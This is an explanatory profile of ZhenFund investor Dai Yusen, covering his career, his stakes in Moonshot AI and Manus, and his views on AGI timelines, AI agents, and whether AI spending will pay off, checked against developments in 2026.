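# Dai Yusen of ZhenFund on AGI, AI agents and the Chinese model race

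## Dai Yusen's career, his investments and where he speaks

Dai Yusen (戴雨森) is a managing partner of ZhenFund (真格基金), a Beijing venture capital firm that invests in companies at or near their founding. He focuses on artificial intelligence. ZhenFund was an early backer of Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi language models, and of Genspark and Manus, which both make AI agents. An agent is software that takes a goal from its user, plans the steps and carries them out. Dai often appears on Chinese technology podcasts, discussing at length where AI is going and which companies will profit.

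Part of Dai's following comes from ZhenFund having invested in both Moonshot and Manus, which are on opposite sides of the contest he comments on. Moonshot trains its own models in China, and China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) explains that Manus builds an agent framework on top of Western models. Dai is also fairly willing to admit mistakes. Yopedia's machine-made summary of a mid-2026 conversation gives his rule as "strong opinion, weakly held". In that conversation he compared feedback from the market to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and said that a slap in the face from the market makes an early investor happy.

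### From Stanford to ZhenFund

Dai earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then went to graduate school at Stanford, according to an older unsigned profile, *Yusen Dai*. At 22 he dropped out and returned to China with a partner to start a company. Other profiles give different figures for what happened next; the figures here come from ZhenFund's team page, where Dai calls the first business model "far from reliable". The well-known venture capitalists they approached all turned them down except Bob Xu, who gave them $200,000 and later co-founded ZhenFund.

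The project failed six months later. With RMB 300,000 left (roughly $45,000), the partners started Jumei, an online shop best known for cosmetics. Dai oversaw product development, operations, online marketing and several product categories. Jumei grew to RMB 10 billion in annual revenue and listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2014 with a market value of $4 billion. Its value then fell by 90%. In 2017 Dai joined Xu at ZhenFund.

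Dai talks about bubbles as readily as breakthroughs, perhaps partly because he watched his own company lose nine-tenths of its share price on a public market, an experience few commentators on AI valuations have had.

### What an early-stage investor does

Xu set up ZhenFund in 2011 with Victor Wang and Anna Fang. He and Wang had earlier helped build New Oriental, an English tutoring school that listed in New York. The Wire China has put the firm's assets under management at about $1 billion. ZhenFund's early investments include Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, and the social app Xiaohongshu, which it backed in 2013.

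An early-stage or "angel" investor buys a share of a company when there is little to judge except the founders, often before a product exists. Most such companies return little or nothing, so the fund depends on the few that do well. If a fund puts equal sums into twenty companies, and nineteen fail completely while one grows fiftyfold, the fund still ends with two and a half times its money. An angel investor can therefore sensibly back a company he thinks is unlikely to succeed. When Dai backs a company, or a whole class of companies, it does not necessarily mean he expects it to succeed.

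The method is also to choose people before markets, as Xu did when he funded founders whose first project failed and who then built Jumei. In the mid-2026 conversation, Dai said he looks for learning ability, leadership, creativity and willpower, and for founders who take up new tools early and form their own judgements. He had followed two young Tsinghua PhDs for years because of their academic work, and they later founded companies in robot software and world models (systems that predict how a physical scene will change). The aim is to find such people before their field becomes fashionable and to be the largest investor in the first round. The pace is slow. Yopedia reports about 100 projects in 2025, of which two were final choices, and three investments by May 2026, but does not make clear whether Dai was counting his own deals or the firm's.

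### What Dai and his firm own

Moonshot AI is the best known of Dai's own investments. ION Analytics' *Deal focus* lists ZhenFund in the company's 2023 angel round, alongside HongShan and Monolith Management. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked at Google and Meta and co-founded Recurrent AI, an enterprise software company. Moonshot first became known for Kimi, a chatbot that could process very long documents. It could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at its launch in October 2023 and 2 million a few months later. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users for Kimi by November 2024 and raised more than $1.3 billion that year. Xiaohongshu, another company ZhenFund had backed, was among the new investors, which gave ZhenFund an indirect interest in Moonshot as well as its direct one.

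In early 2025 the success of DeepSeek, another Chinese model developer, turned investors' attention from user numbers back to model quality, and Moonshot cut its advertising. The stake also carries a legal risk. Five investors in Recurrent AI filed for arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that Yang and a colleague began raising money for Moonshot before they had the necessary waivers. In September 2026 Caixin Global reported that talks over equity were continuing.

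Dai's other AI investments include Genspark, the app-building service YouWare and vLLM, whose open-source software lets companies run language models more cheaply. He also backed Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan. His investments outside AI software include the video game Party Animals and the rocket company Orienspace.

ZhenFund credits Yuan Liu, its other managing partner, with writing the first cheque to Manus, although interviewers tend to treat it as Dai's company. Dai shares in the result as a partner of the firm, but Liu found the company, so it should not count as evidence of Dai's own ability to pick founders.

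ZhenFund's stake in Manus has also changed over time. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025 for about $2 billion, and the early investors reportedly left after the purchase. On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo the deal. By June, ZhenFund was joining HSG (HongShan's English name) and Tencent in a plan to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus announced its return to independence in August. In October it raised more than $500 million from a group that again included ZhenFund, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). Dai was therefore a part-owner when he praised Manus in 2025, but by mid-2026 his firm had probably sold its stake and was about to buy in again.

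Several opinions that Dai repeats would, if true, raise the value of these holdings. He thinks that Chinese model developers have kept close to the American ones and have ideas of their own, which would favor Moonshot. He disclosed the Moonshot stake while making this point in an episode of the podcast 科技早知道, according to a machine transcript, StationLM's *年终总结2* (2025). In the same episode he argued that Chinese founders can now sell software worldwide from the first day, citing Manus, Genspark and the video tools HeyGen and Opus Clip. ZhenFund has invested in all four. He advised founders in 2026 to build general-purpose products rather than tools for one profession, again using Manus and Genspark as models. His remark that China has about ten commercial rocket companies also concerns a business he has invested in.

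Dai also added investments in storage, processors and other hardware in short supply to his portfolio after misjudging how fast OpenAI's sales to companies would grow. These are presumably listed shares, since ZhenFund does not deal in them, and they stand to gain from the heavy spending on data centres that he discusses as an analyst.

On other questions, he says things that could hurt his existing investments. In December 2025, when agent companies were among his firm's best assets, he said that agents were still too unreliable to take responsibility for important work, and that the AI industry might fail to show adequate returns in 2026. These statements deserve more weight than his praise of Chinese founders, because an investor who only wanted to promote his holdings would be unlikely to make them. They are not entirely disinterested, though, since a fund that is still buying benefits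 when prices fall.

The investments listed on ZhenFund's team page do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Dai is therefore freer to judge these two companies than those ZhenFund has backed, though he knows them less well. He has said that Anthropic is relatively closed to China and that most of what he hears about it is second-hand.

### Where he speaks

Dai's main public statements on AI, in order of date, are these:

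- May 2024: a talk that the Chinese technology outlet AI科技评论 published.
- 2025: a contribution to a Chinese-language report on AI and start-ups by Google Cloud (2025), whose other contributors include Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus.
- 14 December 2025: the "Year of R" conversation with Koji Yang on the podcast 此话当真, which traeai's *与 Koji 的 2026 开年对谈* (2025) summarises.
- 31 December 2025: a 90-minute review of the year on 科技早知道, covering models, the business of AI and the largest American technology shares.
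- Mid-2026: a long conversation on models, agents and returns, which refers to events up to May and probably took place on Zhang Xiaojun's show.

The last attribution is an inference, because Yopedia does not name the host. To explain how one person's agent might hire another's, Dai imagined paying Zhang's agent about 10,000 yuan for her private knowledge of how to prepare an interview, of which 1,000 would cover the computing and 9,000 the knowledge. This suggests that Zhang was the host, since a guest would naturally use his interviewer as the example, but he could also have picked her because his listeners know her.

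Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺) is a financial journalist whose show, 张小珺商业访谈录, features conversations lasting two to seven hours. It began in April 2022, and Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录* lists 161 episodes as of October 2026. She has won 13 journalism awards, including prizes from the Society of Publishers in Asia three years in a row. The length suits Dai because a guest who talks for hours has to give his reasons, and listeners can later check which ones were wrong.

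However, Dai and his interviewers move in a small circle. Koji Yang, who founded the podcast Crossing (十字路口), is a venture partner at ZhenFund, so the "Year of R" conversation took place between colleagues. The host of 科技早知道 introduced Dai as an old friend, recalled meeting him at a Manus event in North America and noted that several founders from his portfolio had already been guests. Zhang's guests in the past year have included a partner at HongShan, which invested in Moonshot alongside ZhenFund, and You Kaichao of vLLM, whose three-hour interview from July 2026 appears in StationLM's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*. These hosts ask informed questions, but they have less reason than a rival investor would to press Dai on a company in his portfolio.

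Most of this talk is in Chinese and reaches readers through software that makes mistakes. StationLM's transcript gives his name as "Dai Yusheng" and contains stretches of meaningless English. Yopedia's summary has "Cloud Code" for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and "Antelope" where Dai evidently said Anthropic. The general argument is usually clear, but individual figures are less reliable, particularly in the mid-2026 summary, which comes without the Chinese text.

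### The terms he uses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and size, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. A reasoning model is trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers. When OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in 2024, Dai took it to mean that there was a second scaling law, for thinking time, and he wondered whether Chinese developers could keep pace.

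An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone may download and run it. Dai, like most people in the industry, tends to call such models "open source". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He counts it among the advantages of developers who come second, but denies that it explains all of China's progress.

Dai defines agents using the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. An assistant is level 2, because its user has to keep watching, as a driver does with lane-keeping switched on. An agent is level 3. It plans how to reach the goal, acts, checks its own work and changes course, so the user can attend to other things. By this definition, much of what companies sell as an agent is still an assistant. The software around the model, called the harness, makes an agent's work possible by supplying tools,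 memory, context and a loop that lets the model try again. Dai compares the model to a computer's processor and the harness to its operating system. This comparison favors his investments in Manus and Genspark, since it implies that a user can change the model and keep the rest of the product.

Start-ups often report annualized revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Manus reached $100 million on this kind of measure within eight months of its launch in March 2025. That is a little over $8 million in one month, which would add up to $100 million only if customers kept paying at the same rate for a year. Whether they do is a large part of what Dai means by the "Year of R", his label for 2026. The R stands for return (profits that justify the spending), research (new methods beyond making models bigger) and remember (products that retain what they learn about a user).

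Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Dai sometimes uses a stricter definition. On 科技早知道, he described the goal as a powerful AI that teaches itself, needs few examples, and keeps exploring and evolving. A model that could do most of an office's work would not meet this definition if it had learned the work from an enormous number of examples and stopped learning after its release.

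## AGI timelines and whether model progress is slowing

In late 2024 Dai was betting that AI would keep advancing quickly. A year later he argued that progress had slowed and that AGI would need new research. By mid-2026 he conceded that advances in programming agents had upset one of his forecasts. He gave reasons at each stage, so readers can check them against what models did in 2026.

### ChatGPT and the investments of 2023

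After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese investors looked for a local equivalent. Li reported in *Fear of missing what?* that almost everyone was chasing the next ChatGPT but few had invested yet. ZhenFund joined Moonshot's angel round in 2023.

That investment is better evidence of Dai's thinking in 2023 than his own remarks about the period, which he made later. In December 2025 he described GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as a sudden leap. In the same conversation, according to StationLM's transcript, the host of 科技早知道 recalled that most people in 2023 and 2024 had broadly agreed that sheer scale would work wonders. Backing a company that trains its own large models is consistent with that view, but it doesn't show when Dai expected AGI.

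ZhenFund's *ZhenCraft Review* (2024) lists applications, developer tools and infrastructure as areas of investment alongside foundation models. Of the eight portfolio companies it names, only Moonshot was founded after ChatGPT's release. The others include the image-recognition firms YITU and DeepGlint and the drug-discovery company XtalPi. The occasion for the review was a closed meeting on AI agents in Beijing on 9 March 2024, where Dai was a speaker. More than 300 people applied within a week for just over fifty places. The meeting took place a year before Manus launched, which supports Dai's later remark that the rise of agents in 2025 had not much surprised him.

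### o1 and the second scaling law

Dai saw a second scaling law in o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Computing power produces a different result under this law than under the one for pretraining.

In pretraining, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers found that loss falls with computing power C roughly as L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where L₀ is the unpredictability that no model can remove, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. Because b is small, even a modest reduction in loss requires multiplying the computing power. The developer does this computation once, before release, and every later answer benefits.

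A reasoning model such as o1 also uses computing power when it answers, writing out a long chain of intermediate steps in which it can correct errors and restart with a different approach. The developer trains it to do this through reinforcement learning, often on problems with checkable answers. A user can then use more computing power on a hard question without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed its score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, rising from roughly 20% to 80% as the computing power per question rose a hundredfold. The score also rose with more reinforcement learning, but only about half as steeply on a logarithmic scale, which implies that the same gain from extra training would take about ten thousand times the computing power.

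CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, expected o1 to lead to both massive investment in training and heavy, continuous spending on generating answers. Sequoia Capital, an American venture firm, concluded that the ceiling on AI performance might be higher than people had thought, which was the most important point for AGI. Dai agreed that the discovery was important.

Others were asking at the time whether pretraining had reached its limits. Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* describes a heated debate about whether language models had plateaued. Some people considered o1 the biggest advance since GPT-4, while others thought it was overhyped. Some of the pessimism came from reports that two large models, OpenAI's Orion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, had failed. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, disputed those reports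 and argued that the newer methods would need even more computing power for training than assumed.

Dai says he was firmly optimistic around the end of 2024, when investors were asking whether pretraining had peaked and whether spending on data centres would fall. This was mostly because he expected demand to grow from programming and agents, and Manus did later consume a very large number of tokens. An agent may call a model many times to finish one job, so use can grow quickly even if each new model is only slightly better than the last. This was a good argument for owning chip companies, and Dai was right that demand for computing power would rise. It did not show that pretraining still had far to go, so he could become more doubtful about models a year later without contradicting himself. He was also speaking a year after the event, when he already knew how the bet had turned out.

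### The case for research in December 2025

At the end of December 2025, Dai explained the "research" part of his Year of R in an appearance on 科技早知道. He said pretraining and reinforcement learning could still yield a good deal, but improvement was no longer exponential or in leaps. He thought the leading American laboratories had moved fast in 2025, but their progress was incremental compared with the arrival of GPT-3.5.

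He cited several prominent researchers in support, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had said that the years of scaling were over and that the field was returning to research. Dai's strict definition of AGI strengthens this argument, because a language model's parameters normally stop changing after release. The model can consult notes or earlier messages, but it does not absorb what it learns from a day's work as a new employee would. Continual learning aims to remove this limit. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, went further than Dai in 2025 and called language models a dead end, because they imitate what people say without learning how the world works.

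Dai also pointed to mistakes that no competent adult would make, such as misjudging whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. When developers fix one such error, another appears. He blamed this partly on the models' limited ability to learn, which shows in unusual cases.

Dai then asked who would find the new methods. Large developers compete on benchmark scores, users and revenue, which leaves them less money for exploration and their researchers less freedom to pursue it. Dai had heard that people who pursued a different approach inside a big company ended up outside the mainstream. A separate laboratory, such as Safe Superintelligence, could give them more room. Sutskever started that company after leaving OpenAI, and it had raised $1 billion by September 2024. Dai also saw a commercial reason for this work. He said the mobile internet had mostly rewarded new business models and ways of reaching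 users, while AI was closer to the early chip industry, where heavy spending produced one generation of technology after another.

Others were also looking for a new method. A week earlier, another guest on Zhang Xiaojun's show, 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录, had named online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, as a third paradigm. In July 2026, 凤凰网's *中国量化大佬转身押注AGI，复刻DeepSeek创业路径* (2026) reported the founding of Cosmic Dawn, a Chinese laboratory that fits Dai's description. Feng Ji, who runs a quantitative hedge fund, announced the company with the aim of reaching AGI. It will concentrate at first on continual learning and on scaling at run time, and will not train base models from scratch. It plans to build an operating system for agents, then have thousands of agents work towards one goal, and finally connect intelligent systems around the world. Its founding shows that the idea attracts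 founders and investors, but the company is too new to provide evidence that it works.

The host of 科技早知道 raised one good objection to Dai's argument. He said developers had already collected most of the text on the web but had not worked out how much of it was clean or how best to use it, and he thought much of the progress in Google's Gemini 3 came from better work on data. If so, pretraining could still improve models more than Dai allowed. Another good objection is that with o1, OpenAI found the most important new method of 2024 while running the world's most popular chatbot, so commercial pressure does not always stop a company from changing direction.

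### What he forecast and what he reported

In his best-known remark on AGI timelines, Dai said that expectations had shrunk. In 2023, he said, many people talked of AGI by 2027, but by the end of 2025 they were tracking monthly changes in ChatGPT's daily users and its progress in advertising. He also said researchers fairly broadly agreed that the field needed a new paradigm, with continual learning and world models as the main candidates. Optimists expected the first sign of one within two years, while more cautious researchers expected it to take longer.

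Dai's own forecasts were less specific. He thought that the expansion of what models could do was slowing, and that AI would be enormously valuable in the long run but carried a real risk of disappointing results in 2026. He invoked Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Neither StationLM's transcript nor Yopedia's summary of the mid-2026 conversation records a date for AGI from Dai himself, so it would be wrong to list him among those who predicted 2027 or those who have ruled it out.

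The shift in conversation that he noticed was probably real, but it is weak evidence of a technical slowdown. Analysts would count ChatGPT's users however fast its models were improving, because OpenAI has become a large business. Consumers are also unlikely to notice some kinds of progress. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the researcher Yao Shunyu says that ChatGPT feels much the same to ordinary users as it did a year earlier, and that most of them don't need a model that can reason about Galois theory, a branch of advanced algebra. A model can improve a great deal at mathematics or programming without changing how it answers everyday questions.

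### How the slowdown claim fared in 2026

The most direct test comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

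Because its doubling time is constant, the horizon is growing exponentially, by about tenfold a year at METR's rate. This contradicts Dai's statement that improvement was no longer exponential, at least for the kind of work METR tests. Most of that work is software, and success half the time is far below the reliability a company would want. But Dai himself came to favor a similar measure. Yopedia reports that by mid-2026 he was saying the key number for an agent was how long it could work on valuable tasks.

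Later evidence also weighs against his doubts about pretraining. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) analysed OpenAI's published record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. Loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The data cover one company and one kind of text, so other developers may not have seen the same improvement. Still, investors thought pretraining was exhausted in late 2024, and Dai said in December 2025 that it had stopped producing leaps, only months before OpenAI's progress sped up.

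Mathematics changed even more visibly, too much for 2026 to be called an "incremental" year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, during a wave of AI results. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, was resolved in November by a proof found with AI.

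Dai has a strong reply. He said that scaling existing methods would bring smaller gains, not that progress would stop, and that larger gains would need research. Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall in pretraining loss should have slowed, so an acceleration may well mean that OpenAI found better methods. If so, 2026 was the year of research he had called for, and his mistake was expecting the results later than they came.

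If that is right, it supports his account of where progress comes from but not of who would make it, since the acceleration in pretraining took place at OpenAI, one of the firms he thought too busy competing. The reply also makes the distinction between scaling and research less useful. By mid-2026 Dai was listing "auto research", meaning AI that improves AI, among the three most fashionable subjects in venture capital. If models can do a growing share of the research, companies with more computing power can do more research, and the large developers have the most.

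His claim about AGI in the strict sense has held up better. Time horizons don't measure whether a model learns from few examples, and a model can prove a famous theorem without retaining anything it learned from the work. Someone who shares Dai's definition can accept all the results of 2026 and still think that continual learning is missing.

### Can AI go beyond what people have already done?

By mid-2026 Dai had revised part of his view. He attributed his misjudgement of OpenAI's corporate sales to better agents, which could now work through long programming tasks that they had previously failed to complete. He was also less enthusiastic about investing in new laboratories. They were popular, though not with everyone, and he saw more research-focused ones in America, while Chinese investors tended to prefer robots and other hardware.

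However, he kept a version of the December argument by distinguishing between problems inside and outside the "distribution" of existing human data. A model trained on a vast number of programs and essays will be good at writing more of them. Dai thought that people were still better at making things that had never existed, such as original jokes and new mathematical theories.

Mathematical results from the following months fit this view poorly. The solution to an open problem isn't in the training data, so a model that solves one has done more than retrieve an answer. Some of the results also surprised specialists. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof about the exponent that determines how the number of steps needed to multiply very large grids of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers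 had expected it to be 2.

Dai could answer that solving a problem is different from creating a theory. People posed these problems, and a proof may combine known techniques in a new way without introducing a new idea. The case of quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, offers some support for this. OpenAI's AI proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, a major result that a committee of outside experts accepted. But the committee also complained, in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

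Human mathematicians also build on earlier work and combine known techniques, so if Dai's boundary excludes everything with recognisable precedents, it excludes most of what people do as well. A narrower claim, that AI has yet to invent a fruitful new field or ask the questions that define one, is easier to defend, but far fewer human jobs require that kind of work.

### Jobs, redistribution and safety

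Dai expects AI to cause unemployment that governments will have to address with either a universal basic income or redistributive taxes. He thinks new kinds of work will appear, as they did after the industrial revolution, but that the change will come faster this time. Yopedia's summary does not specify how large the basic income would be, which tax would fund it or how many jobs would be lost.

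His advice to individuals is more developed. He recommends originality, curiosity and work that depends on trust between people. He warns that people who hand their thinking to AI may lose their understanding of a subject, and suggests deliberately doing some things the slow way, such as preparing a book without an AI summary. The advice about originality depends on the boundary that the year's results in mathematics have weakened. His point about responsibility is stronger. AI can write the analysis for an investment, he says, but a person still has to make the decision and bear the loss. That would be true even with a much better model, unless laws and institutions changed to let someone else take the blame.

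Dai has said very little about AI safety and regulation. His closest remark in the mid-2026 conversation was a commercial one, that security worries about agents with access to a user's files make big companies cautious and leave an opening for start-ups.

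## AI agents, Manus and whether the spending will pay

Dai spoke at the Beijing meeting on agents in March 2024, but ZhenFund's report quotes none of his opinions. The fullest record of his views on agents comes from December 2025, after agents had taken off, as he says he had expected.

### Assistants, agents and attention

Dai's levels, borrowed from self-driving cars, depend on whether the user must keep watching (level 2) or can do something else (level 3). In the December conversation, as transcribed by StationLM, he pointed out that ten years earlier, driverless cars could already drive a dozen or so miles. The hard parts were handling rare situations, recovering safely from errors, and having a company that could take responsibility for a crash. Waymo still operated in fewer than ten cities, and Tesla still required drivers to watch the road.

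An impressive demonstration is weak evidence that an agent meets this standard, because an agent that finishes a job nine times out of ten still needs someone watching it. The same software can also be level 3 for one task and level 2 for another. Most people would let it compile a list of restaurants unsupervised, but not file their taxes.

The definition also explains how Dai would measure agents. Consumer internet companies count daily users because they sell those users' attention to advertisers. An agent is supposed to free up its users' attention, so by mid-2026 he preferred to measure how long it could do valuable work alone. According to Yopedia, he summed this up as "attention is not all you need", a play on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. METR's time horizons are the nearest public measure.

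### Manus from launch to independence

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, started in 2022 and first made Monica, an AI assistant. It launched Manus on 6 March 2025. The waiting list reached 3.5 million people, according to RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang*, and the company had to find more computing capacity before it could open access in May. Fortune (2025), citing Chinese media, reported that the company had raised a little over $10 million at launch. By June it had raised $75 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Caixin Global (2025), and by December it had $100 million in annualized revenue.

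Agents are hard to price because, by Manus's estimate, they use about 1,000 times as many tokens as chat. If a chatbot's answer costs the company a tenth of a cent, an agent's job costs about a dollar, and a customer paying a flat $20 a month becomes unprofitable after twenty jobs. Manus charges a fixed fee plus a usage fee, and most of its revenue comes from usage.

Dai said there had been a lot of internal argument about whether to charge for use or by subscription. Charging for use protects the profit margin, but it makes customers hesitate before each job, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber has no reason to hold back. He did not claim to know the answer, and he thought the question was hard to settle by experiment because a company cannot easily put some customers on one scheme and some on the other.

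His rule of thumb is that a developer can charge by the token only for roughly the best models of the moment. After a year the same ability sells at a flat rate, after two years open-weight models offer it almost free, and after three it runs on the user's own device. If that is right, Manus can keep charging for use only by continually moving its customers to harder work.

Manus moved its team to Singapore in mid-2025 and closed most of its Chinese operations. Meta bought the company on 29 December, China's commerce ministry opened a review in January, and the order to undo the sale followed in April. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data and told staff to wind the product down, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy it back. In August Manus warned that it would delete everything certain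 users had generated since the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Dai's firm had backed Manus, and the deletion would run counter to his wish that year for products to remember their users.

Since then Manus has been independent again under its original founders. Its October funding round reportedly valued it at $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*), twice what Meta had agreed to pay. The company plans to hire in China and abroad.

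The case shows that customers will pay within months for an agent whose maker has no large model of its own. It also supports the advice in traeai's summary of the "Year of R" conversation that founders should bet on what the technology will be able to support in six to twelve months. A team that waited for reliable models would have launched after its competitors.

It is much weaker evidence about profit. In October 2026 China Money Network was still citing the revenue figure from December 2025, so it is unclear whether sales kept growing during Manus's months with Meta. It is also unclear how much money Manus had left after paying Anthropic and its other suppliers. The $4 billion valuation is forty times the December 2025 revenue figure and reflects the hopes of investors, some of whom, including ZhenFund, already had money in the company.

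### Who checks the work and who answers for it

In December 2025 Dai gave three reasons for doubting that agents were ready for important work: they still made occasional, unpredictable mistakes, nobody had settled who should be responsible for those mistakes, and people could not check everything that agents produced. He imagined output that was mostly right but perhaps 5% wrong. Users who don't know which 5% is wrong must either check all of it or send it unchecked and hope it is right.

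If a report makes 100 factual statements, five of them wrong, and each statement takes three minutes to check, finding the errors takes five hours. If an agent writes ten such reports instead of one, the reader faces 1,000 statements, 50 errors and 50 hours of checking. A reader with only five hours will check a tenth of the statements, find about five errors and miss the other 45. The error rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5% for the ten reports together to contain only five errors.

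This is a good argument against producing reports just because they are easy to generate, but it is weaker against agents in general. If someone needs all ten reports and would take 20 hours to write each one, 50 hours of checking replaces 200 hours of writing.

A simple rule separates the two cases. Let T be the time a person would take to do a job, c the time needed to check the agent's version, and p the chance that the agent gets it right. Someone who delegates always spends c, and with probability 1 − p must then do the job himself, so the expected time is c + (1 − p)T. That is less than T whenever c < pT. An eight-hour job that the agent gets right half the time is worth delegating if checking takes less than four hours. (The rule assumes that checking catches every failure and that failed work is useless.)

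Programming fits this rule well because a programmer can often run automatic tests in minutes on code that took days to write. A market analysis may take almost as long to verify as to write. Dai's argument about checking therefore gave reason to expect agents to earn money from programming first, and his forecast for OpenAI went wrong on this point.

Responsibility is a separate problem that better models would not necessarily solve. An employee who hands in an agent's report now answers for it. Dai wondered whether organisations might one day excuse the employee because an AI had done the work, and thought this was as much a cultural question as a technical one. He agreed with Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's self-driving work and has spoken of a "decade of agents". The host of 科技早知道 objected that human assistants book the wrong flights too, and that people have been rather harsh on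 AI. He also noted that regulators hold back self-driving cars even where they are already safer than human drivers. The self-driving example arguably helps Dai's case, because it suggests that a low error rate is not enough to make people give up control.

One practical answer is to limit how much an agent's mistake can cost. Manus now offers Cue, an app that gives agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets and lets the user set a spending limit. With a limit of $200, a mistaken purchase can cost the user no more than that, but there is no similar way to limit the harm from an error in an investment memo.

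Dai also saw a market where errors hardly mattered. Chinese companies were turning online novels into AI-made comic videos for people who no longer wanted to read long texts. Viewers did not mind if a character's face changed slightly between scenes. He thought this was a better way to enter film than trying to replace Hollywood from the start, since new technologies often enter a market at the low end.

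### The harness as operating system

By mid-2026 Dai had shifted his attention from the model to the harness, and he listed Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Manus and the open-source agent OpenClaw as examples. He compared the harness to an operating system, with which a user could replace one model with another much as a computer maker chooses between Intel and AMD. Manus comes close to this, since it tests the available models every month.

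OpenClaw shows how much of a product can lie outside the model. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files and a calendar. A "heartbeat" wakes it regularly so it can act without a new instruction, and it keeps a memory file that it reorganises each day. People talk to it through messaging apps they already use, such as WhatsApp and WeChat. None of this requires training a model. Dai recalled that people had once dismissed such products as "shells" around somebody else's technology.

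He gave two reasons a harness could be a lasting business. Users put effort into setting it up, which makes them reluctant to leave. The harness also collects records of real work, which can help improve the next version.

His own examples weaken this argument, though. Claude Code and Codex, two of the strongest agents, belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also make the models they run on. Those companies can train a model and its harness together, and they don't have to buy tokens from a competitor. Dai noted that Codex offered similar abilities for about half Claude Code's price. Manus would struggle to match a discount like that while paying for someone else's model.

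User loyalty may also be weaker than he thinks. After Meta bought Manus, attention moved quickly to OpenClaw, which gathered more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub soon after its release. OpenAI then hired OpenClaw's creator to lead work on personal agents. A programmer who has spent weeks configuring Claude Code probably has more reason to stay than someone who uses a general-purpose agent for occasional research.

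### The year to hand in the homework

Dai worried most about the R for "Return". On 科技早知道 he called 2026 the first big year for AI to "hand in its homework" (交作业). Until then, he said, AI had been in a phase of research and investment, and people had not expected much revenue. Now the sums were very large, and the people funding it wanted to see users and sales. He was not sure AI yet had enough of either.

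Many people answered such worries by pointing out that data centres had no idle chips, whereas telecoms companies had large amounts of unused optical fibre after the dot-com boom. Dai thought this misread the crash. Share prices began to fall in March 2000, while companies were still building networks at full speed, and the unused fibre became obvious only later. He argued that markets trade on expectations, so an investor who waits for chips to stand idle may sell after prices have already halved.

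He seems to have acted on this. The host recalled hearing Dai tell Zhang Xiaojun that he had sold all his shares. Dai answered that he was a trader whose hero was the hedge fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller, not a long-term investor like Warren Buffett.

Alex Zhou of Qiming, another Chinese venture capital firm, takes the opposite view. KrASIA quotes him citing an official figure that token use in China had grown 1,800-fold in two years as one reason to think that AI was not in a particularly severe bubble. That growth shows that people want what the chips produce, but not that they would want as much at a price that covered the cost. Dai's argument is also limited, because one would expect busy networks both in a healthy boom and shortly before a crash, so an investor can't use them to tell which he is in.

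By mid-2026 Dai had a clearer idea of what would count as a return. Companies buy tokens and use them to produce software, which must then raise revenue or cut costs. He thought the last step remained unproven. A company might spend $1 million on tokens and get features that would once have cost $5 million. If its customers pay no more than before and it employs the same people, its profit falls by $1 million. He believed most firms lacked good ideas about what to build more than they lacked programmers. He said many companies that had used huge numbers of tokens in March had already cut back.

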